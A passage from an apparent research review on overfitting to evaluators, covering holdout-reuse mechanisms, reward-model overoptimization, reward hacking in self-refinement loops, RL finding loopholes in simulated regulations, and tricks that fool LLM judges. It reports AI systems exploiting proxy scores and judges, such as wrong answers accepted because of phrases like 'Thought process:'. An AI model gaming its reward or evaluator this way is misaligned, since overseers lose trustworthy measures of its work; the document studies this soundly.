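Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases less information. It compares each new submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is higher by at least a chosen margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best score again, so the participant learns only that the submission brought no clear improvement.

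The proof counts the possible histories of the leaderboard. With a margin of η, the announced score can improve only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it improved and what the new scores were describes a whole history. Given the participant's strategy, this description determines every submission. The strategy therefore fixes the list of all possible submissions before the competition starts, and the bound for fixed submissions applies to that list.

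With high probability, the announced score is then within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true score of the best submission so far. This guarantee holds for any number of submissions k, and the error bound depends on k only through its logarithm. The guarantee does not cover the score of every submission. This restriction is necessary because, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions.

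The Ladder's guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, even the most favorable margin in the theorem allows an error of about 22 points at 95% confidence, twice the error that the simplest boosting attack causes. A million submissions would raise this only to about 26 points. The simulation is better evidence for the Ladder at this size. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining the submissions that had improved the announced score. The bias stayed within the range that the luckiest of k random submissions would reach. Each improvement makes the next one less likely, so the attacker collects only about log k useful submissions.

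The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions being compared. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as a heuristic. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder would do more harm to a search that relies on many small steps, because it does not report real improvements smaller than the margin.

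A more patient attacker can defeat the Ladder on a small test set. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated 120 samples with 1,000 features and shuffled the outcomes so that no feature had any predictive power. About 40 samples supported the public leaderboard. The attacker submitted one model per feature and noted which feature caused the last improvement. The next series of submissions combined that feature with each of the others, and later series added more features in the same way. After ten series, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's public error was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means no predictive value, but its expected error on the final test set was still close to 1. They propose LadderBoot, which reports an average over random resamples of the test data instead of the score itself, making it harder to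 tell which feature helped.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address a slightly different situation, in which an analyst has full access to a training set and wants to check findings against a holdout set many times. The analyst can query the holdout only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout computes the average on both sets. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that this average is close to the holdout average. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

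Until the budget runs out, every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true average. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof depends on the noise, which prevents the analyst from learning much about individual holdout examples. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for limiting how much any one record can influence the published answers.

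The constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about seven million holdout examples even if the budget allows only one overfitted query. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these settings for direct use, and their own experiment used much less noise.

In that experiment, the training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random features and random labels. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although true accuracy was 50%. As in the boosting attack, the estimate was inflated because the analyst used the holdout both to choose the features and to score their combination. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy stayed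 within its tolerance of 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the features were weakly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

An even more restrictive design returns only whether a hypothesis passes or fails on the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows that such a holdout can reject exponentially many false hypotheses if the analyst stops once a few have passed. The stopping rule matters as much as the short answers, because the boosting attack works even when the analyst learns only whether each submission scored at least 50%. About half of the submissions in that attack pass, so each answer is informative. When passes are rare, nearly all the answers are the same and the analyst learns little from them.

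| Method | What a query reveals | What the method guarantees | How many queries it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | The score | Accurate scores for submissions fixed in advance | Exponentially many in n if fixed, only about n if adaptive |
| Ladder | A new score, but only for a clear improvement | An accurate score for the best submission so far | Exponentially many in n |
| Thresholdout | That the training result holds up, or a noisy holdout score | Accurate answers until the budget runs out | Exponentially many in n if fewer than about n² overfit |
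| Generic Holdout | Pass or fail | Few false hypotheses pass | Exponentially many in n if the analyst stops after a few passes |

### Systematic flaws remain

Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout corrects a systematic flaw in the scoring rule. Both guarantees define the true score as the average that the same rule would give on unlimited new data, so if the rule rewards the wrong thing, the true score does too.

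The scheduling program that skipped 99 of 100 transactions would pass both the Ladder and Thresholdout. Its score would clear any reasonable margin, so the Ladder would record it as a new best. The program would perform as well on the holdout workloads as on the training workloads, so Thresholdout, run on a rescaled version of the score, would confirm the result without using any of its budget. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the false score.

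For the same reason, agreement between public and private scores rules out a large chance error but not an exploit. The comparison can reveal a systematic flaw only if the private evaluator does not share it.

### Overfitting in actual competitions

A boosting attack shows what an adversary could do, but most people who reuse a test set are trying to build a better model. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examines 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compares public and private scores, first for all submissions and then for the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be strongest. For competitions scored by accuracy, it also tests whether the gaps between the two scores are larger than random variation would produce.

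They found little or no sign of overfitting from test set reuse. Results varied more among the highest-scoring submissions, but any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were usually competitions with very small test sets or non-random splits. In one competition on brain recordings, for example, the organizers split the data by subject, so the public and private parts differed systematically.

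These gaps are far smaller than the theory permits. One of the competitions was a spam-filtering assignment for a university course, with 1,527 submissions and 1,757 public labels. By the calculation above, the simplest boosting attack with 1,527 queries would inflate accuracy by about 20 points.

Blum and Hardt had suggested an explanation four years earlier. Participants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Similarity between models probably helps too. In the photo quality competition, the best submissions tended to fail on the same examples, so their errors were correlated, which shrinks Smith and Winkler's bias.

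The study is strong evidence about human competitors before 2020, but it transfers less well to automated search. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, and each competition's submissions are spread over many teams. In the photo quality competition, 200 teams made about nine submissions each. In an evolutionary program search, a single optimizer can use the scores of hundreds or thousands of earlier cycles. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, still lists overfitting to benchmarks over time among critics' charges, but that passage reports the criticism without measuring the overfitting. Program searches that keep a private score allow a more direct test, because public and private scores can then be compared for a single optimizer that has used every public score.

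## Experiments with reward models: best-of-n, reinforcement learning and self-revision

To study learned reward models, researchers let an optimizer raise a proxy score while they track a hidden gold score. If both scores rise, the outputs are improving, at least by the gold standard, but if the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the optimizer is exploiting errors in the proxy.

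### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model to provide the gold score. Human ratings would be the natural choice, but collecting enough of them to fit a curve is too expensive for most studies. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on models that follow instructions. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm.

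With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

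These curves average many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", while best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Random error in the proxy could slow the gain but would not normally reverse it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, each extra proxy point still brings a fixed fraction of a gold point on average, the same fraction by which Smith and Winkler shrink an estimate toward its prior. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. More optimization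 makes such a systematic error worse.

### Best-of-n and RL at equal KL divergence

One result seems to count against the idea that feedback makes exploitation worse. Best-of-n, which uses no feedback, exploited the proxy faster than RL per nat of KL divergence. It gained more gold score than RL at the same divergence, and it also began to over-optimize at a lower divergence.

Best-of-n is fast by this measure because it wastes very little movement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what any method can gain. If gold scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a method that moves K nats can raise the average gold score by at most

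σ√(2K).

The proof is the same as the one for the optimizer's curse, with K in place of ln n. For best-of-1,000, K is about 5.9 nats, so the limit is 3.44σ. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-1,000 would gain 3.24σ, the average of the highest of 1,000 Gaussian draws, which is 94% of the limit.

RL changes the scores less for the same KL divergence. Each step builds on the previous one, and some changes affect neither score but still add to the KL divergence. Even small differences in wording can increase it. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as completely different outputs. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

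RL can also move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Even best-of-60,000 moves it only about 10 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at best-of-12,500, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring the answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, though they calculated KL differently for PPO. Best-of-n would need more than 10^65 draws to move 150 nats. A comparison at equal KL therefore covers only the beginning of a long RL run.

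Gao and colleagues' curves can also show how easily each method overshoots its peak. In their RL runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with log n. The table below uses these relations to find where each curve peaks and where it returns to zero, the point at which the whole gain from optimization is lost.

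| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |
| Example of a peak | 100 draws | 1,000 steps |
| Point at which the gain is gone | About 5 million draws | About 2,700 steps |

The examples in the last two rows are hypothetical and assume that the fitted curves hold well past the peak, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain even if the fit were poor. Someone using best-of-n would have to draw 50,000 times the optimal number of answers to lose the whole gain, while someone training with RL would lose it by running for less than three times the optimal length.

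When the methods are compared at equal proxy scores, the curves for best-of-n and RL look much more alike. RL starts with a larger gap between its proxy and gold scores, so less of its early gain in proxy score is real improvement, but it later reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Neither comparison gives the methods the same number of scored answers, and RL differs from best-of-n in more ways than feedback, so the experiment does not establish how much exploitation feedback adds for a fixed number of attempts. It does show that an iterative method can use a practical amount of compute to reach the point where further optimization lowers the gold score.

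### What later experiments confirmed

The rise and fall under RL has appeared in several other model families. Coste and colleagues qualitatively reproduced Gao and colleagues' results with open models. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with the open OPT models.

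*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the RL formula to methods that fit a model directly to preference data without training a separate reward model. Its gold score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer. The formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The fit suggests the decline does not depend on a separate reward model scoring every new output.

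Best-of-n can also lower answer quality at ordinary sample sizes if the proxy is poor. Jinnai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 25% label noise in which quality fell once n exceeded 16. In their own test, where the proxy had little training data, quality fell beyond n = 32. Three public reward models that they used as proxies had average rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with their gold model. One-shot sampling is therefore safe from over-optimization only if the proxy ranks the model's ordinary outputs well.

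The effect of a KL penalty is less settled. In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, a penalty did not improve the gold score at any KL divergence and only made the run level off earlier, much like stopping it by hand. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Coste and colleagues eliminated over-optimization of a single noisy reward model with a penalty weight of 0.2, but this significantly lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

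Aouad and colleagues studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the proxy's training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew approximately with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so a large increase in data yields a modest gain.

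Their theory limits the gain to

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Since p is at most 1, the second term is at most 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons. In this simplified model, moving farther than that cannot raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. Best-of-n rarely goes so far, but long RL runs do so routinely, even if they spend part of the distance on harmless changes.

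Aouad and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of RL. This procedure reweights the 8,192 existing answers to match the distribution that RL with a KL penalty aims for, without training a model or generating new answers. Both methods therefore select from a fixed generator's answers, and comparing them does not test the effect of repeated feedback.

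The gold score also does not always decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with RL against language-model judges and checked them with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Training against judges that did not reason before scoring led to severe reward hacking. With judges that did, the larger judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The models reached almost the maximum training reward with either kind of judge, so the training reward alone could not distinguish the two outcomes.

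All of these experiments kept the evaluator fixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model between rounds reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

### Revising an essay against a judge

RL combines feedback with changes to the weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested feedback alone in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by humans. One copy of a language model acted as judge, giving each essay scores from 1 to 10 and writing suggestions. Another copy acted as author, revising the essay and returning it to the judge, for five rounds in total.

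Each revision replaced its predecessor even if it scored lower, and the author's weights never changed. The scores could therefore affect later essays only because the author read them along with the judge's comments.

For the gold score, Pan and colleagues recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each essay by the same criteria as the judge, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. The researchers also had the model rate each essay in a fresh conversation, without earlier drafts or comments. They call the model in this role the offline judge, and they call the judge inside the loop the online judge.

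With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the online judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or declined in the last few.

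The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Since GPT-3.5 gave the same essays lower scores when it read them alone, the inflated scores depended on the conversation around the essay. Feedback in Pan and colleagues' loop therefore changed the evaluator's judgments as well as the author's drafts. In the experiments with reward models, by contrast, a given answer always receives the same proxy score.

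Pan and colleagues tested the role of the conversation by varying how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three, which gave four settings. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role saw more history than in the setting with one round each. Sharing the same context mattered more than its length. However, with only 23 essays per setting, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that no gap existed.

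Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the offline judge was also the same model and its judgments were not inflated. The paper's results on context fit better with an interaction between shared weights and a shared conversation, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its online scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. This could mean that more capable models are less prone to the problem, though two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

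The experiment shows that an evaluator's scores can diverge from human judgment within five rounds of feedback, even without weight updates or selection. It does not show that one-shot sampling would have done less harm, because it has no best-of-n arm. A direct test would have the author write five independent revisions of each original and the judge pick one, then compare human ratings of that revision with those of the fifth revision from the loop.

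*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) later found a similar weakness in judges that grade factual answers without a reference solution. Self-play against these judges found answers that were plausible but wrong. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer, its acceptance rate for wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. As with the essays, changing what was in the model's context made it a far better judge.

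### Accurate evaluators and good teachers

An evaluator that is ideal for best-of-n can be a poor one for RL. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluator's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. A perfectly accurate evaluator is always optimal for best-of-n, because it gives the highest score to the best of the n answers.

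RL also depends on the size of the differences between scores, which determine each answer's advantage. Suppose a model usually gives one of three answers, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and an evaluator scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The ranking is perfect, but the best answer is only 0.01 above the average instead of 0.5, so the push toward it is 50 times weaker. Multiplying every score by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if the evaluator used most of its range to separate answers that the model almost never gives.

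Razin and colleagues measure this property as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the model's own outputs. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified model that stores a separate number for each answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate evaluator and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate evaluator in the proof scores one good answer far above all the others and ranks almost everything else wrongly.

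To test the theory, the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a high-quality reward model to provide the gold scores. They put all evaluators on a common scale before comparing them. One evaluator compressed the gold scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was 0.11. A learned proxy ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Over six passes through the training prompts, training with the compressed evaluator raised the gold score much more slowly than training with the less accurate proxies.

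In roughly the first two passes, training on a learned proxy raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under a proxy than under gold training, and it could fall because of reward hacking. An evaluator with widely spread scores can therefore work better in a short run, but its errors have more effect in a long one.

High variance in a reward model's scores helps little if it ranks answers incorrectly. In a second experiment with public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every language model, but this did not lead to a higher gold score because its accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed between language models, because the same reward model has a different variance on each language model's answers.

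These results limit what a test can show when it uses the same evaluator for best-of-n and RL. If RL exploits the evaluator less than best-of-n does, this may be because the evaluator's scores are too close together for the model to learn anything quickly, including the exploit. Conversely, an evaluator that passes a best-of-n check may contain an error so large that RL would quickly learn to exploit it.

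### Limits of the gold score and of KL divergence

In most of these experiments the gold score comes from another model, which is also flawed. In Gao and colleagues' riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only how the proxy differs from the gold model, and leaves out how the gold labels differ from what people want.

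As with public and private test scores, comparing the proxy and gold scores cannot reveal an error that both share. Shared errors are likely when the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, or when both models have similar architectures and training data. The rising scores from gpt-oss-120b in the experiment with reasoning judges could therefore reflect better answers, answers that both judges score highly for the wrong reasons, or a mixture. Human ratings would help distinguish these cases, although people can also prefer answers that only seem good.

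KL divergence is a poor measure of both the harm optimization does and the resources it uses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes Pythia models of three sizes trained with an objective that omits the usual penalty for distance from the original model. At similar KL divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL divergence that is safe in one setup may therefore be unsafe in another.

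An average gold score also does not show how common each exploit is. The same decline could come from a slight loss of quality in every answer or from a few very bad answers. In the experiments with mathematics problems described earlier, Lyu and colleagues used known correct answers as the gold standard and counted each type of exploit separately. Every ten training steps, they had the model answer 100 problems twice and recorded the share of the 200 answers that used a given trick and were wrong, but that the judge still accepted. They measured how much this share had risen since training began, so that mistakes the judge already made at the start did not count as exploitation.

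## Experiments that track which loopholes are found

Two optimizers can end with the same gold score after exploiting different flaws. Some researchers therefore list the known loopholes in advance and record which ones each method finds. Liu and colleagues do this for one-shot sampling and three iterative methods in their study of simulated regulations.

### Simulated rule systems

Their testbed, SocioHack, has 72 environments. For the 32 historical environments, the researchers rebuilt real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known gaps in them, and kept the later amendments as an answer key. The subjects include insider trading, airline tickets, drug patents and the salary cap in American basketball. The 20 synthetic environments each contain a planted loophole in a realistic institution. In one, a school system earns points for its graduation rate and can raise the rate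 by persuading weak students to leave. The 20 fictional environments move the synthetic ones to places such as a magical academy but keep the same rules, points and consequences.

The generator is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It reads the rules, a task and a list of what earns and loses points, then writes a strategy in ordinary prose. In the airline environment, for example, each dollar saved earns one point and a successful arrival earns 50. The evaluator is a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. It translates the strategy into a fixed set of actions, estimates their consequences from a description that is not given to the generator, and adds up the points. The task is to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes.

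After a strategy succeeds through a loophole, Gemini writes a patch, a new rule meant to close the loophole, which later strategies must also obey. At the end, Gemini compares each strategy with each real amendment and judges whether they concern the same loophole. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one strategy matches. Precision is the share of strategies that match an amendment, so a strategy that finds a genuine loophole no regulator has closed yet counts as an error. On a sample of 100 pairs, Gemini's judgments agreed with human labels on 93. The two human annotators had agreed with each other on 83, and a third person settled the rest.

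Recall covers everything a method finds, not only its top-scoring output, so the researchers examine all the independent draws in the best-of-n arm. The experiment measures how widely each method searches, not how often the winning output is an exploit.

### The same 60 attempts, used four ways

Each method makes 60 attempts per environment. Best-of-n draws all 60 from the unchanged model under the original rules. Iterative prompting works in rounds and adds the accumulated patches to the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Evolutionary prompting starts from a population of best-of-n strategies and selects two parents, favoring high scores. A language model combines and alters them, and the best strategies are kept for the next round. RL makes ten weight updates with six strategies each, using a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Its prompts also contain patches.

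| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical set, RL has the highest recall and precision. The airline environment has ten amendments, and the recall figures are consistent with ten in every environment, or 320 in total. If so, RL recovered 196 amendments, best-of-n 172, evolutionary prompting 171 and iterative prompting 137. Compared with best-of-n, which uses no feedback, feedback therefore helped in RL, made almost no difference in evolutionary prompting and hurt in iterative prompting.

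Liu and colleagues conclude that weight updates keep the search moving into unexplored weaknesses, and that patches alone do not. The 18-point gap between RL and iterative prompting supports this conclusion, because patches accumulated under both methods and only RL changed the weights. The comparison between RL and best-of-n is weaker evidence, because the two differ in patches as well as weight updates. Best-of-n received no patch feedback, so it could propose the same loophole 60 times without losing score. No arm of the experiment updates the weights under unpatched rules.

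Iterative prompting surprisingly did worse than one-shot sampling, even though it had more information. One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that a patch for one loophole also blocks similar tricks before any strategy has used them, so the method loses the amendments those tricks would have prompted. A long list of prohibitions may also lead an unchanged model to write cautious, legitimate plans.

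One strategy can also match many amendments. An RL strategy for the airline environment matched nine of the ten by combining hidden-city tickets (booking a flight that stops at the traveler's real destination and skipping the last leg), carry-on luggage, a comparison of fuel surcharges and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. Recall can therefore rise because a model learns to put more tricks into each plan, even if it explores no more widely over the whole run. A plan with more tricks is also more likely to match at least one amendment, which would raise precision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the matching judge may give broad strategies too much credit.

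RL might also have exploited the simulator instead of the simulated rules. To check, the researchers showed the generator 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored and one that had not, and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time and mostly chose whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that RL did not simply learn which plans the simulator scores highly, but RL reinforces whatever scored well, even if the model cannot predict the score. Human annotations are somewhat better evidence. Annotators judged the simulator's interpretation of a strategy reasonable in 115 of 128 labels, but when the simulator had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted its interpretation only 74% of the time.

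RL's advantage was also shown with only one generator. With four other open models, RL reached a recall of 46% to 52% on the historical set, below what best-of-n achieved with the original model. The study gives only RL results for these four, so it doesn't show whether RL beat one-shot sampling on any of them.

### Planted loopholes and real ones

On the fictional set, best-of-n beat RL by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the type of loophole. A planted environment has its weakness in one place, so further search finds little once a method has identified it. In a real regulation, several weaknesses interact, and a method must keep adapting as patches close them one by one.

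This cannot be the whole explanation, because the synthetic and fictional sets share their rules, points and planted loopholes but gave different results. RL beat best-of-n by 7.8 points on the synthetic set. RL's recall was almost the same on both sets (51.95% on the synthetic and 52.10% on the fictional), while best-of-n's rose from 44.15% on the synthetic set to 60.60% on the fictional one. Only the setting differed, so something about the invented worlds made independent draws more productive. Perhaps the model writes more varied plans for a magical academy than for a school district, but the study does not measure this.

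The order of discovery also suggests that RL and iterative prompting stopped improving while there were still loopholes to find. On the fictional set, both had reached their final recall by the tenth strategy. Best-of-n, which samples from an unchanged generator, was at 56.35% after ten strategies and went on to reach 60.60%. The plateau in the other two methods resembles the narrowing that can keep a trained model from producing answers it once gave occasionally.

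A transfer experiment gives the explanation more support. The researchers trained with RL on the historical set alone and tested intermediate checkpoints on the planted sets. The best checkpoint scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained directly on those sets with RL, which puts it above 67% on the fictional set and ahead of best-of-n. Practice on real regulations may therefore teach a more general way of searching. Choosing the checkpoint by test score inflates the figure somewhat, but probably not by 15 points.

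### Penalties, defenses and longer runs

Each environment deducts points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all the deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall, because they don't affect the score of a strategy that never incurs them. Even at 20 times the normal size, RL recovered most of the historical loopholes.

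The researchers then tried several changes to training as defenses in three environments, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Recall is the average over the three environments, and high recall means the defense failed.

| Change to RL training | Recall |
|---|---|
| None (sampling temperature 1.0) | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, five strengths | 0.67 to 0.73 |
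| Entropy regularization, three strengths | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Discarding the learned weight changes every three steps | 0.67 |

Temperature controls how varied the sampled strategies are, and lowering it to 0.3 was the strongest defense. It works by reducing the variety that RL also needs to find honest solutions. If each environment has ten amendments, the drop from 0.70 to 0.57 corresponds to four amendments out of 30, and most of the other differences correspond to one or two, which could easily be chance.

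If weight updates drove RL's advantage, discarding the learned changes every three steps should have removed most of it, but the last row shows a loss of only one amendment in 30. Three environments are too few to settle this, but together with the effect of temperature, the result suggests that much of what RL found came from varied sampling and accumulated patches.

In a longer test, the researchers extended RL from 10 to 100 iterations in five historical environments.

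| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches accumulated | Iteration with the best score | Real amendments recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

In most of these environments the score leveled off early. The best airline strategy came from the first six draws, before any feedback, and 99 further iterations under increasingly strict rules never beat it. New loopholes still accumulated through all 100 iterations, but many were variants of earlier ones. A patch often prohibited the visible way of earning points and left the mechanism intact, so later strategies kept the mechanism and adopted the language of the patch. The growing count therefore shows that RL kept finding ways around the patches,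 but it overstates how many separate flaws the regulations had. RL also missed some real flaws, since even the long runs failed to find between 20% and 70% of the amendments.

The researchers pooled the strategies from all methods and, in each of five rounds, patched the most common surviving loophole by adding a rule against it. RL's loopholes survived much longer than those from evolutionary prompting, although closing a single loophole on its own took about as many patches for either method. The same patch stopped many evolutionary strategies that had looked independent. The evolutionary strategies were also less specific and less feasible, so their recall overstates what evolutionary prompting found.

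*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a simpler case of adaptation, with three known families of exploits. When the researchers blocked two of the families, hacking concentrated on the third. When they trained on the gold reward for 80 steps and then restored the flawed evaluator, hacking quickly returned.

### Which loophole takes hold first

SocioHack changes the rules during the search, which makes it hard to tell why a method found one loophole before another. Lyu and colleagues kept each judge fixed and asked which of 14 known tricks RL would exploit first. They predicted this using each trick's exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step.

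They count an exploitation event when the share of answers that use a trick and are accepted despite being wrong is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. They date the event to the first of the two. With 200 answers in each evaluation, five percentage points is ten extra exploits.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 combine four judges, two levels of problem difficulty and three starting models. Another nine test three more judges on hard problems, and the last three use a starting model with no tricks in its fine-tuning data. All the starting models come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Since that model used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3% of the examples for one of the three starting models, 1.2% for another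 and 4% for the third. This varied a trick's base rate in the starting model while each judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same, which separates the effects of the two.

Exposure correctly predicted the winning trick in all 12 runs that had an event, while base rate alone did so in only two. In five of these runs, the winning trick had neither the highest base rate nor the highest acceptance rate, but had the highest product of the two. Exposure also predicted the timing: the number of steps before the first event was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 had an event within the 300 steps of a main run.

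The researchers then predicted the results of six new runs in advance, each with two tricks in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs of tricks for which exposure gave a different prediction from one of the two simpler predictors. In two runs, the starting model produced a lone opening brace about four times as often as the phrase "Thought process:", while the judge accepted the brace on 69% of problems and the phrase on 86%. The brace won both times. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, and every event occurred within the predicted window, but before its center.

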